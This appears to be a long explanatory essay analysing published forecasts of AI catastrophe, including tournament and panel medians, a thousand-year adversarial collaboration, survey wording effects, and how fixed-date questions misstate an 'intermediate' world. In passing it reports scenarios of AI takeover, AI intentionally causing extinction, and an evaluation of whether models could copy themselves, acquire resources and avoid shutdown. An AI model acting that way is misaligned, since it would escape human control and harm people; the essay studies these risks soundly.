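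| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate, 2030–2050 | Yearly rate, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

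The forecasters gave the first three columns, and the yearly rates follow from them. For the tournament's experts, 99.65% of worlds get past 2030 without an AI catastrophe and 95% get past 2050. So 4.7% of the worlds that were safe in 2030 fail over the next twenty years, which is about 0.24% a year. The same calculation for the fifty years after 2050 gives 0.15% a year. (The median forecasters for different dates may be different people, so these rates describe each group only roughly.)

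In every row, the yearly risk is lower after 2050 than in the two decades before it. But the period after 2050 is much longer, so it accounts for more than half of the century's risk according to the tournament's experts (seven of twelve percentage points) and about two thirds according to its superforecasters.

The fall in the rate could mean that the forecasters expected AI to become safer to live with. It could also come from selection, as Esther's falling average did. An expert might give an 18% chance that AI is of a dangerous kind, with a 1.5% chance of catastrophe every year from 2030, and an 82% chance that it is harmless. Her forecasts would match the tournament experts' figures almost exactly, and she would expect only 18% of worlds to end in an AI catastrophe, however long they lasted. A colleague who thought the danger would stay at 0.15% a year for ever would report the same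 figures but be certain that a catastrophe would eventually happen. We can't tell these two views apart using forecasts that stop in 2100, which is one reason to want forecasts for a thousand years.

A third possibility is that some worlds reach secure flourishing and are no longer at risk. The rates in the table cover every world that hasn't had an AI catastrophe, including any that are securely flourishing. If, on average, 36% of those worlds were securely flourishing between 2050 and 2100, the experts' rate would fall from 0.24% to 0.15% even if the yearly risk for worlds still in the middle stayed the same. Neither the tournament nor the panel's survey of risks gives a probability for flourishing, so we can't check this explanation.

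The superforecasters' figures for a nuclear catastrophe, 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, imply that its yearly rate also falls by a third after 2050, from about 0.07% to 0.045%. They may have expected safer arsenals or wiser governments, or people may just not raise their probabilities enough when a date is far away. For catastrophes not caused by humans, their yearly rate is tiny and nearly constant, so they could hold a rate steady when they saw no reason for it to change. Since the rate falls for nuclear catastrophe too, I would be wary of concluding that the fall for AI reflects a theory about AI.

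The tournament has other weaknesses as evidence about timing. One participant later recalled answers that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, though a few careless answers don't affect a median much. The Forecasting Research Institute announced the first accuracy results in September 2025, but these could cover only questions that had already come due. It will be decades before anyone can score the forecasts for 2050 and 2100.

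The 2026 panel's expert forecasts for slow progress are close to those of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and its forecasts for rapid progress are close to those of the tournament's experts. The two groups in the tournament may therefore have disagreed partly because they pictured different speeds of progress. The tournament's results give this some support, since its superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that transformative AI or AGI would arrive by 2070. But the 2022 and 2026 forecasts came from different people answering different questions, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

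The danger by 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The ratio falls to five by 2050 and is the same by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the yearly danger from mid-2026 to 2030 is already about 0.2%, the same as in the following two decades, whereas the 2022 experts had expected the danger to be low for the first few years.

Subtracting any of these figures from 100% doesn't give the probability of an intermediate world, because the questions are about deaths, not permanent losses. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 9% chance to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance to extinction, so they expected most catastrophes to leave survivors. But a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent without killing many people wouldn't count as a catastrophe. A world with no catastrophe might also be flourishing rather than intermediate.

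### What forecasters expect by 2035

No published forecast seems to give a probability for an intermediate world in 2035, but we can work out part of one from the panel's figures. If the risk is spread evenly between 2030 and 2050, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2035 is about 0.3% with slow progress and 2% with rapid progress. For these experts, the probability of an intermediate world in 2035 therefore depends mainly on whether secure flourishing could arrive by then, which the panel hasn't forecast.

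The closest question is Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* With 27 traders, an AI winter (a long slump in AI development) had 42%, benign superintelligence 30%, an effective international moratorium 15% and "Other" 13%. If benign superintelligence counts as flourishing and everything else as intermediate, intermediate outcomes had 70%. That 70% is conditional on humanity surviving to 2035. The question also assumes that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, so someone who expects AI development to continue with neither superintelligence nor catastrophe has to choose "Other". After one more trader joined and another Ṁ121 was traded, an AI winter fell to 33% and "Other" rose to 23%.

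The LEAP panel has also forecast the speed of progress up to 2030. In the wording that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario and 28% to choose the slow one, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. These figures are easy to misread as the chances of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented them that way, and a reader objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

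We can't use 23% and 28% as weights to combine the panel's risk figures for rapid and slow progress into a single forecast, because they are expected shares of the vote rather than probabilities. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to vote for "rapid" because she expects panelists to disagree. Another expert could give the same answer because she sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone votes for "rapid". Panelists also choose the scenario that fits best, so they might vote for "rapid" even if progress had gone far beyond that scenario.

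The experts' forecasts for 2040 show more clearly how much change they expect. They use the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expert gives AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8 by 2040, 24% at level 9, 11% at level 10, and 30% at a lower level. The superforecasters' figures are nearly the same.

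This scale measures the size of the change, not whether it is good, so level 10 could be Singularia, Paperclipalypse or an enormous mixed result. But we can use it to estimate a rough minimum probability for the middle. If a technology no more important than electricity can't bring about either secure flourishing or existential catastrophe, the experts' figures imply at least a 65% chance of being in the middle in 2040. If a change as large as agriculture can't either, the chance is at least 89%. The figure for 2035 should be higher still, unless worlds often leave the middle and come back. The experts weren't asked whether smaller changes could bring about these outcomes, and a war or an engineered disease could still destroy a society in which AI is only as important as electricity.

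Forecasters also expect AI to have a larger effect than they did before. Among those who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Shorter-term forecasts can go out of date within weeks. In the same survey, the median expert thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

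Other answers from the panel suggest what an intermediate world might be like. The median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Together these imply about a 31% chance by 2035. The superforecasters' figures imply 35%. The median expert also gives a 75% chance that by 2034 the United States, Britain or the European Union will have restricted the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both the disaster and the restriction could easily happen in an intermediate world, and neither would end the intermediate period.

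With rapid progress, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two today (China and Russia). That would be a move towards AI-Dystopia, but the forecast doesn't cover whether those governments could be removed. Expected cybercrime losses differ less between the scenarios. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025, and for 2031 the median expert expects $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

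The panelists expect mixed results in everyday life too. Asked about the next twenty years in the United States, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. Nearly three quarters of the experts expected people to become better at solving problems, and over two thirds expected them to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so an expert who expects AI to be good for the United States on balance might still see a fair chance of disaster. A "somewhat positive" effect would also fall well short of secure flourishing.

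Several organisations have also written detailed scenarios, which are easy to mistake for forecasts. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, has published two for 2035 under the name AI Pathways, without giving a probability for either. In the Tool AI pathway, people get many of the benefits usually expected from AGI by using powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act independently. In the d/acc pathway, progress is decentralised and democratic, and favours defensive technologies over offensive ones. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements".

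Foresight worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about milestones in each pathway. Even good answers wouldn't amount to a forecast of the world in 2035, because many different worlds could reach the same milestone, and a whole scenario can't be more likely than its least likely part. The two pathways could also overlap, since a world might have both decentralised power and tool-like AI. Either could be an intermediate world in 2035, but Foresight chose them because people often mention such futures and rarely describe them in detail, so their selection is little evidence of how likely they are.

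The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help policymakers plan, includes a more alarming example. In its "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, the economy grows substantially and many people lose their jobs. Developers race each other and neglect safety, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. In 2030 this is still an intermediate world, because the severe harm these systems could cause hasn't happened yet.

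## Why do sceptics and worried experts come closer over a thousand years?

Forecasts that stop in 2100 don't show whether the danger from AI later fades or lasts for ever. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half worried about it, about the next thousand years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the sceptics' final median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, while the concerned group's was 20%. For a broader set of severe outcomes within the thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

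### Who took part?

The project, which ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the Institute's 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, the Institute took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. It expected all 11 people in this group to put the risk above 10%, but three started at 10% or less.

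The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. By the end, both groups could state each other's arguments well but had hardly changed their minds. The sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them credited the political response to AI risk in the preceding months.

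The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens after 2030.

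### What do the percentages cover?

For the 2100 question, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept yearly world output below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars), or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is much narrower than Bostrom's definition. A permanent dictatorship wouldn't count, nor would an AI takeover that left most people alive.

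The thousand-year question covered six outcomes. Three involve human extinction, caused intentionally by people using AI, intentionally by AI systems, or accidentally by AI. In the fourth, AI or people using it reduce the population to less than half its 2023 level without wiping it out. In the other two, well-being becomes very low, either because people use AI to do great harm or because AI lowers it without human direction. Well-being counts as very low if the median country scores below 4 out of 10 when people rate their own lives. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7.

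Subtracting 0.12% from 30% doesn't give the sceptics' probability of existential catastrophe after 2100, because the two figures cover different outcomes as well as different dates. A fair comparison uses the forecasts for the six outcomes by 2100, which the sceptics put at 7.6% and the concerned group at 35%.

Counting more outcomes reduces the ratio between the sceptics' and worried experts' forecasts for 2100 from about 170 to about 5, although the gap grows from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cuts the gap to 10 points.

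The way the groups were selected may also partly explain this. The Institute chose these people because they disagreed about 2100, and groups chosen for disagreeing about one question usually disagree less about another.

### What did each group fear?

Participants divided their probabilities for 2100 among eleven outcomes, assuming that nothing other than AI caused extinction first. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The first six rows of the table are the severe outcomes.

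| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls by over half, no extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |
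| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Something else | 1% | 4% |

Extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's total for the severe outcomes but less than a hundredth of the sceptics' total, nearly nine tenths of which is very low well-being. Nobody divided the probabilities for later centuries in this way, so the sceptics' 30% could be mainly about very low well-being while the concerned group's 40% is mainly about extinction. If so, the groups agree much less than their totals suggest.

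Very low well-being needn't be permanent either. Suppose a surveillance state made most of the world wretched from 2150 to 2190, and then people overthrew it and recovered. This would count as a severe outcome under the thousand-year question, even though the world had stayed intermediate throughout. Some of the 30% and 40% is therefore the probability of a terrible period in a world that stays intermediate.

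The other rows are closer to a forecast of intermediate worlds at a single date than anything in the 2022 tournament. If we count middling well-being, powerful AI that isn't widely deployed, and no powerful AI as intermediate worlds, the sceptics give about 56% to an intermediate world in 2100 and the concerned group gives 26%. The concerned group is much more worried about extinction, but it also gives nearly three times as much probability to a world with very high well-being as the sceptics do.

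These sums are rough. Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%, and the sceptics' medians add up to 78% and the concerned group's to about 92%. High well-being isn't necessarily secure, and a world without powerful AI could be in any condition.

### When did they expect the danger?

The participants also estimated when one of the six severe outcomes might occur. The yearly rates below are calculated from their medians, with the same method as for the tournament.

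| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Sceptics' yearly rate | Concerned yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 0.10% | 0.56% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| None in 1,000 years | 70% | 60% | | |

The concerned group put nearly all the danger in this century. Its median forecasts imply that a world that reaches 2100 without a severe outcome has only about a 6% chance of one in the following nine centuries. This fits the view that advanced AI will soon either cause a severe outcome or make one unlikely. The sceptics thought the next century would be slightly more dangerous per year than this one, and that considerable risk would remain after that.

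Even so, the sceptics' forecasts imply a lower average risk per year after this century. If their rate for this century continued, the chance of a severe outcome by 3023 would be about 64%, more than twice their forecast. As with the tournament's falling rates, the lower forecast could reflect safer AI, selection, or a reluctance to raise probabilities for distant dates.

The 30% comes from the sceptics' median of 70% for no severe outcome. Adding up their medians for the three periods instead gives 39.6%, almost the same as the concerned group's 39%. Both calculations are legitimate, and they can differ because the median respondent may be a different person for each question. The choice between them changes the sceptics' figure by about ten points, which is the whole remaining gap between the groups.

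### Did the sceptics expect the middle to last for centuries?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked by what year, if ever, participants would agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This would require AI to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

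Yet both groups thought powerful AI was likely by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. So the typical sceptic seems to have expected people to live alongside powerful AI for at least 350 years and stay in control of the world. The typical concerned participant expected people to lose that control within 22 years of the survey.

The sceptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. AI that could do 95% of cognitive work might still need people for important parts of the rest. It might also lack the physical skills to control resources, or run short of useful training data. Societies might decide not to deploy it widely. One sceptic, under the alias James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected AGI to take longer than others thought, with further delays before it became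 misaligned and before it could kill everyone.

Forecasts of economic growth support the idea that the groups disagreed about speed. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics (11.2%) was below the lowest in the concerned group (15%). The growth question is easier to interpret than the one about displacement because people already measure output.

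A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that "displacement" could mean many things. People might defer to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences, or choose well-aligned AIs to inherit their resources. So two forecasters could expect the same future and disagree about whether AI had displaced anyone in it.

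These dates are also an unreliable guide to how long the intermediate period lasts. A sceptic who answered 2450 might expect secure flourishing under human control by 2150, in which case the intermediate period would end three centuries before displacement. One concerned participant gave a 10% chance to an AI takeover that didn't cause extinction, perhaps because the AI took time to use up Earth's resources or kept people for some purpose of its own. Some such worlds could remain intermediate long after people had lost control.

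The concerned group's forecasts also imply that displacement by AI needn't be a disaster. If its median member saw a 50% chance of displacement by 2045 but only a 35% chance of a severe outcome by 2100, that leaves at least a 15% chance that displacement happens and none of the six severe outcomes has occurred by 2100. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard displacement as bad.

I therefore think the dates are good evidence that the sceptics expected humans to stay in control for a long time, but weaker evidence that they expected an intermediate world to last. To establish the latter, someone would have had to ask them when the world might become securely good.

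A long period of human control wouldn't necessarily be calm. One sceptic raised their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.4% to 1.1% because they worried about a period when AIs have growing control over people but aren't yet clearly superior. The sceptic compared this period to a Thucydides trap, in which a rising power and an established one are prone to fight.

### How much are these forecasts worth?

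Each median is based on at most 11 answers, and opinions varied widely within the groups. The final forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100 ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The least worried member of the concerned group was therefore much closer to the most worried sceptic than to most of their own group.

Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years. Many participants had doubts too, and one described a forecast as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate". Some answers changed a lot with more thought. Concerned participants were asked about AI killing increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes on the question, most treated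 such events as a major reason for greater worry. After about an hour, the median participant thought such events would make existential catastrophe less likely.

Readers disagreed about what to conclude from the sceptics not changing their minds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a superforecaster from the 2022 tournament argued that a long, complicated argument is probably weak if it can't persuade careful people who have spent many hours on it. A participant in the 2023 project objected that the Institute had picked these people because they were sceptical. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics took a position between them, arguing that the lack of movement was still informative because even people chosen for their scepticism might have moved up by a few points if close study had exposed flaws in their reasoning.

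We can't take the sceptics' thousand-year figure of 30% as the view of superforecasters in general, because the Institute had left out anyone who gave extinction from AI a 1% or higher chance. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* lists the 30% beside the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts), which makes this mistake easy. Those medians came from much larger groups answering a narrower question. Less sceptical superforecasters might have given more than 30%, or placed more of the risk in this century.

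No published study seems to have repeated the thousand-year questions with the same people. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, revisits the limits of adversarial collaboration, but the 30% and 40% figures still reflect what 22 people thought in spring 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4. The Institute's newer panel is larger, but its published forecasts of AI catastrophe stop at 2100.

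## When do fixed-date questions misstate the middle?

When a five-year trial of a cancer drug ends, some patients are usually still alive. The doctor running the trial knows that each of them survived for at least five years, but not how much longer they will live. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because it stops before anyone knows the outcome. It would be equally wrong to record these patients as cured or to leave them out.

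A forecast for a fixed date describes the world only on that date. If the world is still intermediate at the end of 2050, the middle has lasted at least that long, but if it has already left the middle, an answer for 2050 alone won't show whether it left in 2031 or 2049. An accurate answer can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to judge how things will end or how long the middle will last.

### Worlds that haven't had AGI yet

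Some worlds will be intermediate in 2050 only because nobody has built AGI by then. Forecasts from the LEAP panel give a rough idea of how many. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and when they would agree if they did. The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80%. If the panel does agree, the experts' median forecasts put the chance that it does so by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

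Multiplying these figures by 80% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These results are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

Suppose that every world without AGI is intermediate, and that half of the worlds with AGI are too. The second assumption is invented to illustrate the problem.

| Date | AGI exists | Middle, no AGI | Middle, with AGI | Whole middle | Share of the middle without AGI |
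|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 2050 | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 2065 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 57% |
| 2100 | 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 33% |

The middle gets 80% in 2050, but three quarters of that comes from worlds without AGI. In the worlds with AGI, the middle has only even odds, so the 80% doesn't imply confidence that people can live with advanced AI. By 2100 most of the intermediate worlds have had AGI, which makes the later forecast more informative about whether the middle lasts after AGI arrives.

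Even the worlds that have AGI in 2050 have had it for very different lengths of time. On these figures, half of them got it after 2039. If a world got AGI in 2049 and is still intermediate a year later, that is little evidence that it is stable.

The definition of AGI also affects which worlds count as tested. The Institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available, costs at most five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. A company could keep an equally capable system to itself for years, or run one that costs ten times as much as its staff. The world would then have no AGI by this definition, although it might already face most of the danger.

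If a world without AGI is still in the middle in 2050, that isn't evidence about what AGI would do to it. Such a world might stay in the middle after AGI arrives, and in some of these worlds AGI may never arrive.

### Outcomes that nobody can see yet

A world can also look intermediate after its fate is settled. In *My views on doom* (2023), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time, and a 20% chance that most humans would die.

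Christiano's estimates imply a probability of at least 26% that the future is ruined but most people are alive. These worlds make up about a third of those in which most people survive. All of them would count as successes on a question about whether humanity is still alive, but a judge who looked at health, incomes and crime might call many of them intermediate.

It is hard to tell how many of these futures would look like that. One reader asked Christiano what they would be like, noting the enormous difference between *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and efficient torture. Christiano's percentages don't separate the two. Another commenter thought that in about half of AI takeovers, many people would live on in fairly reasonable conditions. A fixed-date question is most likely to misclassify those worlds.

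A good outcome can be just as hard to see. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, but the World Health Organization didn't declare the disease eradicated until 1980, after a long search for further cases. Similarly, by 2050 researchers might have a method of aligning AI that always works, and the great powers might have an agreement that none of them could gain by breaking, while most countries still have slums and hospital waiting lists. An observer would call this world intermediate, although hardly anything could stop it from reaching secure flourishing.

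In the 2050 example, intermediate worlds with AGI had a 20% probability. If 6 of those 20 percentage points were worlds that had already lost control for good, and 4 were worlds that had already secured a good outcome, the headline figure for the middle would still be 80%, but only 10 points would be left for worlds with AGI whose future was still open.

### Disasters and dictatorships that end

Fixed-date questions can also make the middle look too small, particularly if people treat every terrible event as an ending. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths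 or more than $100 billion in losses. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output, and the world would normally recover from it, though it would be dreadful for those who bore it.

It also matters whether a question is about something happening *by* a date or still being true *on* it. Suppose AI disasters strike at a rate of 0.5% a year, each takes twenty years to recover from, and none is permanent. Starting from the end of 2026, the chance of at least one disaster by the end of 2100 is about 31%, but the chance that the world is still recovering from one on that date is about 9%. Since no disaster ends the middle for good, a forecaster who subtracted the 31% from the middle's probability would be treating every past disaster as permanent.

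Temporary oppression causes the same problem. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about AI systems taking over administrative decisions by 2030. It resolves positively if, for example, AI systems in some country restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months, or keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. In 2020 many governments restricted the movement of far more people than that, and later lifted the restrictions. McCaslin and colleagues meant the question as a warning sign, so a short duration makes sense, but it would be a poor test of whether a society had become a permanent dystopia.

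### Mixed worlds without a label

Some questions make judges choose the nearest label from a short list. Tailcalled's market on the five worlds does this if none of them fits, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks which of three scenarios reality "most closely mirrors". Imagine a world in 2150 where people live to 150, AIs far more capable than humans run the economy, and a third of the population has no political rights. A judge choosing among the five worlds might call this Singularia because of the technology or AI-Dystopia because of the politics. If she chose Singularia, a world that belongs in the middle would be counted outside it.

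Researchers use middle options when they have them. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them to imagine "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divide 100% probability among five descriptions of its long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2023 medians of 10% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad". It also cites a similar survey from 2019 with medians of 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral" and 10% for "on balance bad".

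This is probably the closest thing to a large survey on how likely the world is to end up in the middle. But "overall impact in the long run" could mean either the world's final state or the sum of everything that happens along the way. A person who expected a wretched century followed by a million good years might answer "on balance good" or "extremely good" depending on how she added them up. "On balance good" might also describe a secure and happy world that falls short of utopia.

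### Time already spent in the middle

A snapshot taken late in the century can hide decades of intermediate life. With Daniel's constant exit rate of 3%, the middle has a probability of 11% at the end of 2100. The expected time spent there since the end of 2026 is the area under the probability curve:

(1 − exp(−0.03 × 74)) / 0.03 ≈ 30 years

So the world spends on average about 30 of the 74 years in the middle, even though it will probably have left by the end. Those 30 years matter to anyone deciding how to run schools or pensions over the whole period.

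Very different forecasts can give the same 11% for 2100. If the exit rate were about 22% a year for the first ten years and zero afterwards, the expected time in the middle would be 11 years. If the rate were zero until 2090 and about 22% a year for the last ten years, the expected time would be 68 years. A question about 2100 alone can't distinguish these forecasts from Daniel's. The table summarises how a fixed date can mislead.

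| What an observer sees on the date | What may also be true | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediate world without AGI | AGI arrives later and ends it | Middle looks too durable |
| People alive and fairly comfortable | They have lost control for good | Middle looks too durable |
| Ordinary problems continuing | A very good outcome is already secure | Middle looks too durable |
| A disaster or a dictatorship | The world later recovers | Middle looks too small |
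| Huge change of mixed value | The judge has only extreme labels that fit | Middle looks too small |
| Catastrophe or flourishing | Decades of intermediate life came first | Time in the middle disappears |

### How wording moves the answers

Even someone who understands all this may answer similar-looking questions differently. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three recent estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, without stating a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

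These figures are answers to different questions, so they can't be read as a ranking from least to most worried. Hubinger's implies a chance of at least 1% a year on average. Williams's implies about 33% a year, but only if no one acts to prevent it. Irving's doesn't imply any yearly rate. One person could consistently hold all three views if she thought regulation or a slowdown was very likely to come soon and would postpone much of the danger.

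The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists sensitivity to framing among the limitations of expert surveys. AI Impacts has the best evidence for this, because it randomly assigns respondents different wordings. In 2023, half of them said how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues found that the first group's forecast reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

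That puts the 50% chance at 2040 for one group and 2057 for the other. The first group's answers imply that most worlds in 2050 would already have the technology for machines to do every human task, while the second group's imply that most wouldn't. A forecaster who used these answers to estimate how much of the middle was untested in 2050 would get quite different results depending only on how AI Impacts had asked the question.

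The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. Respondents to the same survey gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents were asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers individually. Perhaps thinking about a surgeon's work made them more doubtful.

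AI Impacts published the fourth edition of its survey in September 2026, based on answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the even-chance date had moved to 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Both dates had come closer, but they were still 56 years apart. The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences AI Impacts sampled from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, a long time in this field.

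In 2023 the survey's respondents received one of three versions of a question on extinction. The general version asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. Another asked about the same outcomes within the next 100 years. Adding the limit lowered the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% from 47% to 41%.

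Taken at face value, this small drop means that researchers expected most of the danger within a century. That fits their answers about tasks, but it fits less well with their answers about occupations, in which almost half of the probability of full automation fell more than 100 years away. The answers to the third version make any such reading doubtful. That version covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, so it should have received a lower probability than the general version. Instead it received a higher one, with 51% of respondents giving it at least 10%. This inconsistency is nearly as large as the drop that seems to show when researchers expected the danger.

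Respondents also gave a higher probability to extinction when asked about it directly. On the question with five options, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run impact was 9%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment on the general version of the extinction question. Nearly every outcome in that category would also count as "extremely bad", and the five-option question assumed that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which should have raised the answers. Its three options between the extremes may have reminded respondents of other possible outcomes.

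The median can also exaggerate changes between editions. The median answer to the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the new edition, but Portfolio gives a mean of 18.3%, only two points higher than before. People tend to answer with round numbers, and nearly half had already answered 10% or more in 2023, so it took only a few more to move the median from 5% to 10%.

The mean across all three versions is 18.2% in the new edition. If they are the same three as in 2023, that average combines a forecast for the next 100 years with two that have no date. It may fairly summarize how worried researchers are, but it can't show how much of the danger they expect by a particular year.

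The most extreme example of a wording effect comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier work with college graduates. When asked for the probability of extinction as a percentage, the graduates gave a median answer of 5%. Grace and colleagues note that answers about the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between wordings, and were much lower when people saw examples of the odds of rare events. Experts who work with numbers may be less affected by wording, but we shouldn't assume they are unaffected.

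### Do forecasters allow enough for longer periods?

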